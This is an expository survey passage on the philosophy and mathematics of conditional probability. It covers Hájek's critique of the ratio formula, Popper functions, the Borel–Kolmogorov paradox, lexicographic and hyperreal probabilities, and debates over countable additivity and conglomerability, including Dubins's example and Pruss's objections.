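Many philosophers and textbooks call the ratio formula the definition of conditional probability. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) argues that the formula is instead an analysis of a concept people already had. People judged how likely one thing was given another long before Kolmogorov, and philosophers rely on such judgments when they use conditional probabilities to explain learning or confirmation. The formula therefore fails if it gives no answer where the ordinary concept gives a clear one.

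Hájek takes it as obvious that the probability of any possible proposition, given itself, is 1. Suppose someone conditions on learning that a die landed on an odd number. Her credence that it landed even is now 0. Her credence that it landed even, given that it landed even, should still be 1, but the ratio formula gives 0/0. Chances raise the same problem. If a coin landed heads at noon, then on Lewis's view the chance at 12:01 that it landed tails is 0. Lewis also holds that if the world is deterministic, every false proposition has chance 0, so whether the ratio formula is adequate would depend on physics.

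Infinitesimals don't help with the die, because conditioning gives the even numbers probability 0, not an infinitesimal probability. A defender of regularity can consistently say that the even numbers are no longer in the person's sample space, but then the ratio formula covers only conditions that the person has not yet ruled out.

In other cases the condition has no probability, or only a vague one. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is 1/2, even for someone who has never heard of Joe and has no credence about what he will do. A person's credence that the Democrats will win the next election may be vague, but her credence that a fair coin lands heads, given that they win, is exactly 1/2. One could represent her vague opinions by a set of precise probability functions and apply the ratio formula to each. Hájek objects that the formula does not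 cover such sets, and that choosing the functions that fit her opinions already requires knowing her conditional credences.

Hájek's last example is a dart that lands in one of Vitali's sets, which have no probability in the standard theory. Given that the dart lands in the set, the probability that it lands there should be 1. Infinitesimals do help here, because Bernstein and Wattenberg's probability gives the set a positive infinitesimal value, and the ratio of that value to itself is 1.

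Hájek also objects that infinitesimal probabilities are "ineffable". The usual construction depends on a free ultrafilter that nobody can specify, so nobody can say exactly which infinitesimal is being assigned. He compares this to saying that a coin lands heads with probability x, for some x between 0 and 1. He adds that relative frequencies cannot be infinitesimal, even in the limit, so anyone who identifies chances with limiting frequencies cannot use infinitesimal chances to avoid dividing by zero in the ratio formula for conditional probability.

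The complaint about ineffability has little force in the case of the five tickets, because the answer is the same for every infinitesimal and can be calculated in the small field generated by a single infinitesimal, which needs no ultrafilter. The complaint has more force when the condition is an infinite set. Given that the winning number is a square, the probability that it has an odd number of digits is about 0.24 if one takes the generalized limit along the initial segments ending at 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, but about 0.76 if the segments end at 10, 1,000, 100,000 and so on.

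Hájek concludes that conditional probability is the basic notion. The ratio formula still constrains it whenever both unconditional probabilities are precise and the condition's probability is not 0.

### Popper functions

Popper functions put this proposal into practice with real numbers. Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, uses the following axioms, which go back essentially to Rényi:

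1. P(B | B) = 1.
2. If A₁ and A₂ are disjoint, P(A₁ ∪ A₂ | B) = P(A₁ | B) + P(A₂ | B).
3. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C).

In the simplest version, B and C can be any nonempty events. The unconditional probability of A is its probability given the whole sample space. When P(B | C) is positive, dividing by it in the third axiom gives the ratio formula. When P(B | C) is 0, the axiom leaves P(A | B) open, although larger or smaller conditions may still restrict it. For example, if ticket 8 has probability 1/10 given a set of ten tickets, and five of those tickets, including ticket 8, have probability 1/2 given the ten, then ticket 8 must have probability 1/5 given the five.

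Halpern describes a Popper function for the fair lottery, essentially due to Stalnaker, in which the events are the finite and cofinite sets. Given a finite set B, the probability of A is the fraction of B's members that are in A. Given a cofinite set, every cofinite set has probability 1 and every finite set has probability 0. Ticket 8 therefore has probability 0 before the witness's report and 1/5 after it.

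### Kolmogorov's method and the great circle

Kolmogorov's own solution treats the condition as one possible result of an experiment. Let F be the family of events that the experiment settles. The probability of A conditional on F, written P(A ‖ F), is a function of the experiment's result, and it must satisfy

∫_B P(A ‖ F) dP = P(A ∩ B) for every event B in F.

The equation requires the conditional probabilities to average out to the correct unconditional probabilities. If B is a single result of the experiment and has positive probability, the equation gives the ratio formula. If every single result has probability 0, as when the experiment measures a continuous quantity, the equation still restricts the function as a whole.

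Hájek gives an example he credits to Émile Borel, in which a point is chosen at random from the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth, with regions of equal area equally likely. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. The equator has area 0, and therefore probability 0, so the ratio formula gives no answer, but Kolmogorov's method gives 1/2.

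The method can also give two answers to one question. Exactly half of the great circle formed by the Greenwich meridian and the opposite meridian lies within 45 degrees of the equator. How likely is the point to be within 45 degrees of the equator, given that it is on this circle?

Suppose first that the experiment finds which great circle through the poles contains the point. Neighboring circles are farthest apart at the equator and meet at the poles, so a thin slice between two of them has most of its area near the equator. The share of that area within 45 degrees of the equator is sin 45°, so the conditional probability is about 0.71. Now suppose the experiment measures how far the point is from the Greenwich circle, and on which side. Each result places the point on a circle parallel to the Greenwich circle, like a line of latitude around a tilted axis. A thin band along the Greenwich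 circle has the same width all the way round, so half its area is within 45 degrees of the equator and the conditional probability is 1/2.

Strictly, Kolmogorov's equation fixes only averages, so one could change the value for a single circle without violating it. The values 0.71 and 1/2 come from requiring the probability to vary continuously from each circle to its neighbors. The difference between them is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The two values don't contradict each other, because they belong to different experiments. But a person who learns only that the point is on the Greenwich circle, and not how anyone found out, has no family of events with which to calculate the probability.

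Approximating the circle by ever thinner strips leads to the same difficulty. Hájek points out that if the strips around the equator are wider in the west than in the east, the probability of the western hemisphere can exceed 1/2.

A regular hyperreal probability gives a single answer for the Greenwich circle without requiring the choice of a family. But that answer depends on how the points of the finite sets used to construct the probability are spread along the circle. Uniformity over the sphere does not determine this, because the points on the circle are an infinitesimal share of the total. Using infinitesimals therefore replaces the choice of a family with an earlier choice about how to construct the probability.

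### Lexicographic probabilities

A lexicographic probability system is a sequence of ordinary probabilities μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, ... in order of importance. To compare two events, one uses μ₀ first, then μ₁ if they tie, then μ₂ if they still tie, just as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed the version that Halpern studies.

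Suppose a coin might land on its edge, but this is infinitely less likely than heads or tails. Then μ₀ assigns heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and μ₁ assigns the edge probability 1. To condition on an event, one drops every measure in the sequence that assigns the event probability 0 and applies the ratio formula to each of the rest. If the coin lands on its edge, only μ₁ remains. Halpern compares this to a person with a main hypothesis and a backup, who turns to the backup after an event that had probability 0 under the main hypothesis.

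Such a system translates easily into hyperreal numbers. In this example it becomes (1 − e)μ₀ + eμ₁, which gives heads and tails probability (1 − e)/2 each and the edge probability e. A third measure μ₂ would get weight e², reducing the weight of μ₀ to 1 − e − e².

Lexicographic systems cannot represent the fair lottery, even if the only events are finite and cofinite sets. Halpern proves this by considering the first probability in the sequence that gives some finite set of tickets a positive value. To give the right conditional probabilities, such as 1/2 for ticket 3 given that ticket 3 or ticket 8 wins, this probability must give every ticket the same positive value, which is impossible for a real-valued probability with infinitely many tickets.

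Rényi's older version avoids the problem because it allows measures with an infinite total. The lottery then needs only two measures. One assigns 1 to cofinite sets and 0 to finite sets, and the other is the improper prior that gives every ticket weight 1.

### How the theories are related

McGee proved in 1994 that if P is a regular hyperreal probability, the standard part of P(A ∩ B)/P(B) is a Popper function. He also proved the harder converse, that every Popper function for which contradictions are the only impossible conditions arises in this way from some regular hyperreal probability.

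For finitely many outcomes, McGee constructs the hyperreal probability by sorting the outcomes into ranks. Outcomes with positive unconditional probability have rank 0. Rank 1 contains the outcomes that have positive probability given that no rank 0 outcome occurs, and so on until every outcome has a rank. The hyperreal probability of an outcome of rank k is its conditional probability within that rank multiplied by eᵏ, with a small adjustment to make the total 1. For the coin, heads and tails have rank 0 and the edge has rank 1. If there are infinitely many propositions, McGee does this for each finite collection of them and combines the results with an ultrafilter.

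McGee concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern proves a more general version of the theorem but rejects this conclusion, because the approaches match only if infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities are ignored. The table gives Halpern's results for all three theories, including an earlier theorem by Wolfgang Spohn about countably additive systems.

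| Theories compared | Finite sample space | Infinite sample space |
|---|---|---|
| Popper functions and lexicographic systems | They match one to one if each measure gives probability 1 to some event that all earlier measures give 0 | The same match holds under countable additivity but can fail without it |
| Lexicographic systems and hyperreal probabilities | They match if one ignores differences that never affect which of two real-valued bets has the higher expected value | Every lexicographic system has a hyperreal equivalent, but some hyperreal probabilities have no lexicographic equivalent |
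| Popper functions and hyperreal probabilities | They match if one ignores infinitesimal differences between conditional probabilities | Same as in the finite case |

The fair lottery is one example of a failure on infinite spaces. Another is a Popper function on the natural numbers that makes every number infinitely more likely than all smaller ones, so the largest member of any finite set has probability 1 given that set. To represent this function, a lexicographic system would need the first measure that gives 2 a positive value to come before the first that gives 1 a positive value, the first for 3 to come before the first for 2, and so on without end. This is impossible because the measures in such a system are well ordered, which rules out an infinite series of ever earlier ones.

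Countable additivity does not make lexicographic systems as general as hyperreal probabilities. Halpern's example has outcomes with probabilities

1/2 + e, 1/4 − e, 1/8 + e/2, 1/16 − e/2, 1/32 + e/4, ...

and adds the real parts and the coefficients of e separately, each as an ordinary infinite sum. The coefficients of e cannot serve as a second probability measure because some are negative. One might try to make them positive by adding a fixed multiple of the real parts. But the real parts shrink faster than the coefficients do, so no multiple is large enough.

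### What a Popper function leaves open

Many hyperreal probabilities produce the same Popper function, and some of these lead to different preferences between bets. Suppose one person gives heads 1/2 + e and tails 1/2 − e, where e is a positive infinitesimal, and another gives each exactly 1/2. Their conditional probabilities have the same standard parts, but only the first person prefers a $1 bet on heads to a $1 bet on tails. She would switch to tails if that bet paid more by any real amount, however small. Halpern notes that no Popper function can represent these preferences, but a lexicographic system can, with a fair μ₀ and a μ₁ that gives heads probability 1.

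Two hyperreal probability assignments can differ on whether events are independent and still be equivalent for bets with real payoffs. Suppose each of two coins has infinitesimal probability e of landing on its edge. If the two events are independent, both happen with probability e². If both instead happen with probability e³, while each coin's own probability stays at e, the events are not independent, because learning that the first coin landed on its edge lowers the second's probability of doing so from e to e². The two assignments are still equivalent by Halpern's test, because they rank all real-valued bets in the same way. They also have the same Popper function, which gives the second coin probability 0 of landing on its edge, whether or not we condition on the first having done so.

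Popper functions answer Lewis's argument from learning as well as infinitesimals do, so any reason to prefer infinitesimals must come from these finer comparisons. The person who slightly prefers heads has a definite disposition, so at least some of the extra detail can describe a person's beliefs, though Easwaran doubts that any of it does. It is harder to say what fact about a person would make her probability e² rather than e³, unless judgments of independence are themselves such facts.

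### Popper functions and NAP

McGee's hyperreal probabilities need not satisfy the axioms of non-Archimedean probability (NAP). In *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, Brickhill and Horsten prove a corresponding theorem for NAP. Every regular NAP probability is infinitesimally close to a Popper function. Every finitely additive Popper function is also infinitesimally close to a regular NAP probability, though the NAP probability may need a different sample space from the Popper function's.

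An example they credit to Arthur Pedersen shows why. Ticket 0 has infinitesimal probability e, and tickets 1, 2, 3, ... share the rest in the proportions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Given that ticket 0 or ticket 1 wins, the probability that ticket 0 wins is infinitesimal, so the Popper function gives it 0. NAP requires the probability of one ticket given a pair to be a positive real number, so no NAP probability on these tickets can make this conditional probability infinitesimally close to 0.

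Brickhill and Horsten solve the problem by replacing each outcome with an infinite set of points. For the coin that might land on its edge, heads, tails and edge each get infinitely many points. The finite sets used to construct the probability contain equal numbers of heads points and tails points, and the number of each is greater than the square of the number of edge points. If a set contains m edge points, they make up less than 1/m of it, so the edge's probability in the generalized limit is infinitesimal. As NAP requires, no individual point is infinitely more likely than another. Unlike McGee's construction, this one also produces a probability that obeys NAP's rule for infinite sums.

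They also prove that, when all weights are equal, every NAP probability has a lexicographic form, which is a sum of real multiples of units, with each unit infinitely smaller than the one before. The sum may continue beyond an ordinary infinite sequence of terms. For example, the probability of an even number can be 1/2 − 1/(2α), which has coefficient 1/2 for the unit 1 and −1/2 for the unit 1/α. The more likely of two events is the one with the larger coefficient at the first unit where their coefficients differ.

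Brickhill and Horsten conclude that Popper functions, NAP and lexicographic probabilities are "in a good sense interchangeable". This does not conflict with Halpern's result about the fair lottery, because the two use different kinds of lexicographic representation. Halpern requires one sequence of probability measures for all events, whereas Brickhill and Horsten give each event its own sequence of coefficients, which may be negative, and different events may use different levels. So their theorem orders the probabilities lexicographically, but it does not turn a NAP probability into a sequence of real-valued probability measures.

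### Learning in the long run

In standard probability theory, a person who keeps conditioning on new evidence expects to reach the truth. Suppose she watches an endless series of coin tosses, and let H be any hypothesis about the series that has a probability. In 1937 Paul Lévy proved a special case of what is now called the martingale convergence theorem. It implies that she has credence 1 that her credence in H will approach 1 if H is true and 0 if H is false.

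The philosopher Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that this is immodest. One hypothesis is that the results are eventually constant, with only heads or only tails from some toss onward. No finite run of tosses can rule out this hypothesis or its negation, yet the theorem requires the person to be sure that her credence will converge to the truth about it.

*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) responds by moving the example into Nelson's framework. The coin is tossed ν times, where ν is greater than every standard natural number. Huttegger calls such numbers unlimited and all other natural numbers limited. Every possible series of results has positive probability, so the ratio formula gives a unique credence in H after any number of tosses, even when the observed run had infinitesimal probability. A person's credence converges to the truth if it is infinitesimally close to 1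 or 0, whichever is correct, after every unlimited number of tosses. This implies that a limited number of tosses can bring it within any non-infinitesimal distance of the truth.

Huttegger proves that convergence occurs with probability infinitesimally close to 1 if and only if the tosses provide no unlimited information about H. This condition means that, at each unlimited stage taken separately, the credence is almost certain to be infinitesimally close to the truth already. If the condition fails, the credence has a positive, non-infinitesimal probability of not converging.

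Convergence therefore fails for the hypotheses whose truth depends substantially on results beyond every limited stage. Huttegger's main example is the hypothesis that the last toss lands heads. If the tosses are fair and independent, the credence in this hypothesis stays at 1/2 through toss ν − 1 and then jumps to 1 or 0, so convergence fails with probability 1. The same happens for any particular toss at an unlimited stage. By contrast, Huttegger finds it plausible that limited evidence can approximate the truth about whether the long-run frequency of heads is 1/2.

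Whether a hypothesis belongs to the problematic group also depends on the person's prior credences. Someone whose credence that the coin has two identical sides is infinitesimally close to 1 can learn almost everything about the last toss from the first one.

Something close to the classical result holds for all these hypotheses. With probability infinitesimally close to 1, the person's credence changes by any given noticeable amount, such as 0.1, only a limited number of times. An ordinary infinite sequence of real numbers converges exactly when it has finitely many changes of each size. In Nelson's framework, the corresponding condition is weaker than convergence, because a single large change can come at an unlimited stage, as it does with the last toss.

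Huttegger presents the new results as refinements of the classical theorem, which remains true. The main example cannot arise in a classical infinite series, because every toss comes at some finite stage and there is no last toss. Huttegger says that a similar treatment is possible for other hypotheses that limited evidence can neither confirm nor rule out. The reply to Belot thus allows a Bayesian to doubt that she will reach the truth, but it replaces the endless series with a very long one that has an end.

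## What is lost with countable additivity

The classical convergence theorem depends on countable additivity. A fair lottery on the natural numbers violates this rule whether each ticket has probability 0 or an infinitesimal probability. With infinitesimals, other rules can partly replace countable additivity, and one of them also covers uncountable collections. But these rules still allow a person to know beforehand that her evidence will lower her credence in a hypothesis, whatever that evidence is.

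### Why ordinary infinite sums fail

An ordinary infinite sum is the limit of its partial sums. If the terms are positive, this limit is also the least upper bound of the partial sums. But the real numbers are the only ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. In the hyperreals, the set of all infinitesimals has none, and neither does the sequence e, 2e, 3e, ... of partial sums for a fair lottery in which each ticket has infinitesimal probability e.

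Cantor used such sequences to argue against infinitesimals in general. He held that no sum of infinitesimals, however long, could reach an ordinary number such as 1. He gave the argument very briefly, and Wenmackers and her co-authors reconstruct it as follows. The sequence e, 2e, 3e, ... stays below 1, so it should have a least upper bound b. Since b − e is too small to be an upper bound, some term ne exceeds it. Then b is less than (n + 1)e, which is still infinitesimal. Zermelo replied that the argument shows only that b does not exist. The number (n + 1)e is itself a term of the sequence, so b is not an upper bound.

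Infinite sums of ordinary real numbers fail too. The partial sums of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never come within an infinitesimal of 1, so they do not converge to 1 in the hyperreals. In the hyperreals built from sequences, a series of positive terms never converges, because for any positive hyperreals d₁, d₂, d₃, ... there is a positive hyperreal d smaller than all of them. To construct d, let its nth term be half the smallest of the nth terms of d₁, ..., dₙ, so that from position k onward its terms are smaller than those of dₖ. Suppose a series of positive terms had a limit, and let d₁, d₂, d₃, ... be the distances of its partial sums from that limit. The partial sums would never come within d of the limit, which contradicts convergence.

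More infinite sums converge in some smaller fields. In the Levi-Civita numbers, for example, e + e² + e³ + ... converges to e/(1 − e), because the powers of e eventually fall below any given positive number. But e + e + e + ... has no limit there either.

### Hyperfinite additivity

In a hyperfinite lottery with tickets 1, 2, ..., H, transfer provides a replacement. If A₁, A₂, ..., A_N is an internal list of disjoint internal events, where N may be an infinite hypernatural number, then

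P(A₁ ∪ ... ∪ A_N) = P(A₁) + ... + P(A_N).

This is hyperfinite additivity. The sum on the right follows the rules for finite sums and needs no limit. For example, if each of H tickets has probability 1/H, their total probability is exactly 1.

The rule does not apply to the events {1}, {2}, {3}, ... when the list includes only the ordinary natural numbers, because that list has no last member and its union is external. In the hyperreals built from sequences, the union of an ordinary infinite sequence of disjoint, nonempty internal sets is always external. Countable additivity therefore cannot fail for internal events. Loeb's construction of countably additive measures depends on this fact.

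### Perfect additivity

Non-Archimedean probability (NAP) has a rule for ordinary infinite sets. For a collection of disjoint events Aⱼ with union A, Benci and colleagues first calculate, for each finite set λ of outcomes,

σ(λ) = the sum of P(Aⱼ | λ) over all j.

Only finitely many of the events contain a member of λ, so all but finitely many of these terms are 0. By finite additivity, σ(λ) equals P(A | λ). The generalized limit of σ is therefore P(A), as perfect additivity requires. The collection can have any infinite size, so the rule avoids the arbitrary stopping point that de Finetti objected to in countable additivity.

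The proof is short because the same generalized limit defines both the probabilities and the sums. Wenmackers and her co-authors note that such a sum, unlike an ordinary infinite sum, depends on the choice of ultrafilter. It also depends on which outcomes the terms belong to. Every ticket has probability 1/α, and there are countably many even-numbered tickets and countably many whose numbers are multiples of four, so an ordinary sum would have to give both collections the same total. In NAP, with a suitable family of finite sets, the first sum is 1/2 and the second is 1/4. A list of the individual probabilities is therefore not enough to work out the probability of a union, as it is in Kolmogorov's theory.

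The new sums can also differ slightly from the ordinary ones. Along the initial segments {1, 2, ..., n}, the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... has the generalized limit 1 − 1/2^α rather than 1. For the total to be exactly 1 in NAP, the probability of each ticket n must be infinitesimally greater than 1/2ⁿ.

### Countable additivity of the standard part

Taking the standard part of each probability turns a fair lottery on the natural numbers into a version of de Finetti's lottery, whichever infinitesimal and ultrafilter one chooses. The resulting probabilities are finitely additive, because the standard part of a finite sum is the sum of the standard parts, but they are not countably additive, because each ticket has probability 0 and the whole set of tickets has probability 1.

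Yoaav Isaacs, Hájek and John Hawthorne claim more broadly that using infinitesimal probabilities is "much the same as denying countable additivity", because the standard parts need not be countably additive. They add that a sum of countably many nonstandard numbers is undefined. Bottazzi and Katz reply that this leaves out hyperfinite additivity, which plays the corresponding role, and that the standard part of a hyperfinite measure may well be countably additive. They note that any model based on a countably additive measure has a regular hyperfinite counterpart whose standard part is also countably additive. One can even use a hyperfinite counting measure to prove that length is countably additive. Bottazzi and Katz regard both countable and hyperfinite additivity as convenient mathematical tools with no basis in physics, and mention that the physicist Richard Cox's postulates for probability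 do not include countable additivity.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, since "need not be" is compatible with "may well be". For Bernstein and Wattenberg's dart, if an event has a length, the standard part of its probability equals that length, so the standard part is countably additive on those events. It cannot be countably additive on all subsets of the interval, because countably many shifted copies of Vitali's set fill the interval, which has probability 1, while each copy has an infinitesimal probability, whose standard part is 0.

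For the lottery on the natural numbers, Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne are right. Loeb's measure on the tickets 1, 2, ..., H is countably additive, but it gives the set of all ordinary natural numbers probability 0. Nearly all the probability belongs to tickets with infinite numbers, which the lottery on the natural numbers doesn't have.

### Conglomerability

A partition divides the sample space into disjoint events, called cells. Suppose a person will learn which cell contains the actual outcome, and that her credence in E given any cell is between 0.3 and 0.4. Her present credence in E should then be between 0.3 and 0.4 too. De Finetti called this condition conglomerability. It holds for all finite partitions, because P(E) is an average of the conditional probabilities of E given each cell, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. With countable additivity, the same reasoning works for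 countably infinite partitions.

In a fair lottery on the natural numbers, conglomerability fails for some partitions. Divide the tickets into groups of three, each with one even number and two odd ones:

{2, 1, 3}, {4, 5, 7}, {6, 9, 11}, ...

Given that the winner is in a particular group, the probability that it is even is e/(3e) = 1/3. This is true for every group, so conglomerability requires the even numbers to have probability 1/3. Now divide the tickets into groups with two even numbers and one odd one:

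{2, 4, 1}, {6, 8, 3}, {10, 12, 5}, ...

By the same reasoning, the even numbers must have probability 2/3. They cannot have both probabilities, so conglomerability fails for at least one of the partitions.

If the even numbers have probability 1/2, it fails for both. A person who is about to learn which group of the first kind contains the winner knows that her credence in an even number will drop from 1/2 to 1/3. If she is about to learn which group of the second kind contains it, she knows her credence will rise to 2/3.

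Perfect additivity does not prevent this. The first 12 tickets include three complete groups of the first kind, with one even number each, but also 8, 10 and 12, whose odd partners are all greater than 12. In longer initial segments, about a quarter of the tickets are still even numbers from incomplete groups, which raises the share of even numbers from 1/3 to 1/2. The generalized limit keeps this contribution, although every group is complete in the infinite set.

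Conglomerability can fail even when a probability is not fair. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved that every real-valued probability that is finitely but not countably additive violates conglomerability for some countable partition. In *Nonconglomerability and hyperreal-valued probability*, Pruss (2012) applies their theorems to the standard parts of hyperreal probabilities. If a hyperreal probability P gives every natural number an infinitesimal value, there are an event E, a countable partition and real numbers a < b such that P(E) > b but P(E | C) < a for every cell C. P(E) therefore exceeds each of these conditional probabilities by more than an infinitesimal. Pruss points out that this failure also violates Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which links a person's present credences to the credences she expects to have later.

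### Dubins's example

Lester Dubins described a more dramatic case in a letter to de Finetti. A fair coin toss determines how a natural number is drawn. If the coin lands heads, the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. If it lands tails, the number comes from a fair infinite lottery. A person learns the number but not how the coin landed.

If each ticket in the fair lottery has probability e, Bayes's theorem gives

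P(heads | n) = (1/2 × 1/2ⁿ) / (1/2 × 1/2ⁿ + 1/2 × e) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿe).

For every ordinary number n, 2ⁿ is finite, so 2ⁿe is infinitesimal and the result is infinitely close to 1. The person becomes almost certain that the coin landed heads, even if the number is a billion. She could have predicted this before the draw, when her credence in heads was 1/2. In de Finetti's lottery, where e is 0, she becomes completely certain.

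Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, show how large such a gap can be. Any finitely additive real-valued probability is a unique weighted average of a countably additive part and a purely finitely additive part. The weight of the second part is an upper limit on how far conglomerability can fail. In de Finetti's version of the example, the fair lottery is the purely finitely additive part and has weight 1/2. The credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 1, so the gap is 1/2, the largest their theorem allows.

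Nothing strange happens with finitely many tickets. The table gives the credence in heads after learning n when the fair lottery has about a thousand or about a million tickets.

| Number learned | 1,024 tickets | 1,048,576 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.99997 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 15 | 0.030 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.00003 | 0.030 |

Small numbers are evidence for heads and large numbers for tails. With H tickets, heads and tails are equally likely when 1/2ⁿ = 1/H, so n = log₂ H, which is 10 for 1,024 tickets and 20 for 1,048,576.

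The calculation also works for an infinite hypernatural number H of tickets, if the last ticket gets the tiny probability left over in the heads case. Since H is larger than 2ⁿ for every ordinary n, log₂ H is larger than every ordinary number. Drawing any ordinary number is therefore strong evidence for heads, and only infinite numbers favor tails. The fair lottery picks a number above log₂ H with probability infinitely close to 1, so numbers that favor tails come up in about half of all draws. Averaged over all H tickets, the credence in heads is exactly 1/2, as it should be.

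A lottery on the natural numbers has no tickets above log₂ H, so the fair lottery must produce a natural number, and every natural number is evidence for heads.

A defender of NAP cannot dismiss the example as ill-formed. Although "heads and 7" and "tails and 7" cannot both be single outcomes in NAP, because one would be infinitely more likely than the other, we can suppose, as with ticket 0 earlier, that both drawings take place however the coin lands and the coin only decides which number is announced. Learning the announced number still makes heads almost certain.

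### Are infinitesimals too small?

In 2012, Pruss used Dubins's example against using infinitesimals to save regularity. He argued that people who adopt infinitesimals to avoid giving possible events probability 0 end up with a problem at least as bad. In *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries* (2012), he then set the paradoxes aside and argued that every infinitesimal is too small to be the probability of a single ticket winning. He published this argument as *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries* (2014).

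Suppose each ticket in a fair lottery on the natural numbers has the infinitesimal probability u. Let K be the hypernatural number closest to the square root of 1/u. K is infinite, but infinitely smaller than 1/u. In a hyperfinite lottery with K tickets, each ticket should have probability 1/K, which Pruss considers unproblematic. But 1/K is infinitely larger than u, even though the second lottery has a ticket for every ordinary natural number and many more, so each of its tickets should be less likely to win than a ticket in the first. The same argument applies to every infinitesimal u, so the right probability would have to be greater than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number. No such number exists, and Pruss concludes that the first lottery is incoherent.

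Wenmackers and her co-authors reply that the argument compares probabilities from two different theories. The value 1/K comes from an internal theory such as Nelson's, which assigns no probability to the set of ordinary natural numbers. NAP can also describe a lottery on the K tickets, after a second round of the ultrafilter construction. Each ticket in this larger lottery is then less likely to win than a ticket in the lottery on the natural numbers.

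This removes the contradiction, but a ticket in a fair lottery with K tickets then does not have probability 1/K in NAP. Its probability is instead 1 divided by the numerosity of the set of tickets, which is much larger than K. Anyone who finds 1/K obvious will see this as a drawback. Still, Pruss's argument depends on using both ways of counting together, and NAP uses only numerosity.

Pruss also argues by analogy. Suppose someone says that each ticket in a three-ticket lottery has probability 1/100, even though one of them must win. These probabilities are clearly too small, because they are far below 1/3, which does make sense for three tickets. For a countably infinite lottery, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... make sense, and each is infinitely larger than u, so u is too small as well.

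Wenmackers and her co-authors answer that one has to compare the sums as well as the terms. In a fair lottery with k tickets, for example, ticket n has probability 1/k, which is smaller than 1/2ⁿ when n is below log₂ k and larger when n is above it. The later tickets make up the difference, and the generalized limit preserves their total contribution as k grows. In the infinite lottery, however, no ticket n has a probability above 1/2ⁿ, which is the same feature that makes Dubins's example strange.

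### Howson's reply

Howson accepts the calculation in Dubins's example but denies that the person should act on it. She can use Bayes's theorem to calculate how likely heads is given each number, but it doesn't follow from the theorem that she should condition on the number she learns. If she knows that conditioning will make her almost certain of heads whatever number she learns, and still has credence 1/2 in heads, then in Howson's view she has implicitly rejected conditioning. He quotes a similar remark by Jos Uffink that a probability which is certain to go down must have been too high.

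The usual arguments for conditioning are weaker here. One is that people who update in any other way are open to a Dutch book. Howson answers that a guaranteed loss would require infinitely many bets, one for each number that might come up, while de Finetti's definition of incoherence covers only finite sets of bets. The same answer applies to a person who does condition. She might pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed tails, then sell it back for almost nothing, whichever number she learns. But only two of the infinitely many transactions ever take place, which makes this defense less convincing.

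Howson's other point is stronger. A standard argument for conditioning is that it leads to the choices with the highest expected value, as judged beforehand. The proofs assume a finite partition or countable additivity, and in Dubins's example the conclusion is false. Suppose the person has to guess how the coin landed. If she conditions, she always guesses heads and is right with probability 1/2. De Finetti suggested that she instead guess heads if the number is at most k and tails if it is larger. In his version of the lottery, she is then right with probability

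1/2 × (1 − 1/2ᵏ) + 1/2 × 1 = 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.

For k = 10, this is more than 99.9 percent. With infinitesimals, it is lower by only ke/2.

No ordinary number k is the best cutoff, because raising it by one always helps. With H tickets, the best cutoff is log₂ H rounded down, and conditioning gives the same cutoff. In the lottery on the natural numbers, using a cutoff k amounts to ignoring all the evidence except whether the number exceeds k. Someone who uses k = 10 is almost sure of heads after seeing 10, but gives it a credence of about 1 in 1,000 after seeing 11. Nothing about the two numbers justifies such a change. Howson shows that conditioning loses its usual justification here, but he does not give a definite rule to replace it.

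Howson's reply is also awkward for defenders of infinitesimals. One of their main arguments, which goes back to Lewis, is that a regular probability lets a person condition on anything she might learn. If she should not condition on the number in Dubins's example, regularity loses this advantage in a case where the evidence had infinitesimal probability. This does not trouble Howson, who thinks regularity is not worth saving. He also regards examples like Dubins's as isolated and sees no problem for conditioning in ordinary inductive reasoning.

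### The same problem without numbers

A similar problem arises even without hyperreal numbers. In *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability*, DiBella (2018) derives it from comparisons of confidence alone. These comparisons have the form "at least as confident in A given B as in C given D" and obey axioms that the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed in 1940.

The example uses two independent fair lotteries on the natural numbers. Let A be the event that the second winning number is larger than the first. Given any particular first number, only finitely many second numbers are not larger, so a person should be at least as confident in A as in one of two equally likely outcomes. Given any particular second number, only finitely many first numbers are smaller, so she should be at most as confident in A as in one of three equally likely outcomes. If her confidence were conglomerable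 for both partitions, her unconditional confidence in A would have to meet both conditions, which is impossible.

DiBella compares conglomerability to proof by cases. If A follows from each of several cases and one of the cases must hold, then A is true. Under conglomerability, a person who would have at least a certain level of confidence in A in every case should have at least that level now. Koopman's axioms guarantee this for finitely many cases, but it fails for infinitely many. De Finetti thought such failures only appear to conflict with logic, but he understood probabilities as betting ratios. DiBella suggests that the failures seem odder if comparisons of confidence describe real attitudes.

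One could respond by requiring monotone continuity, the comparative version of countable additivity. If each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃, ... contains the one before it, and a person is at least as confident in B as in each of them, monotone continuity requires her to be at least as confident in B as in their union. A fair infinite lottery violates this. Let B be the event that any ticket except ticket 1 wins, and let Aₙ be the event that one of the first n tickets wins. B contains tickets 2 to n + 1, which are as likely to include the winner as tickets 1 to n, so B is at least as likely as every Aₙ. But the union of the Aₙ is the whole lottery, which is more likely than B. Monotone continuity therefore rules out the lottery. DiBella notes that writers on comparative probability have called the condition attractive without giving much of an argument for it.

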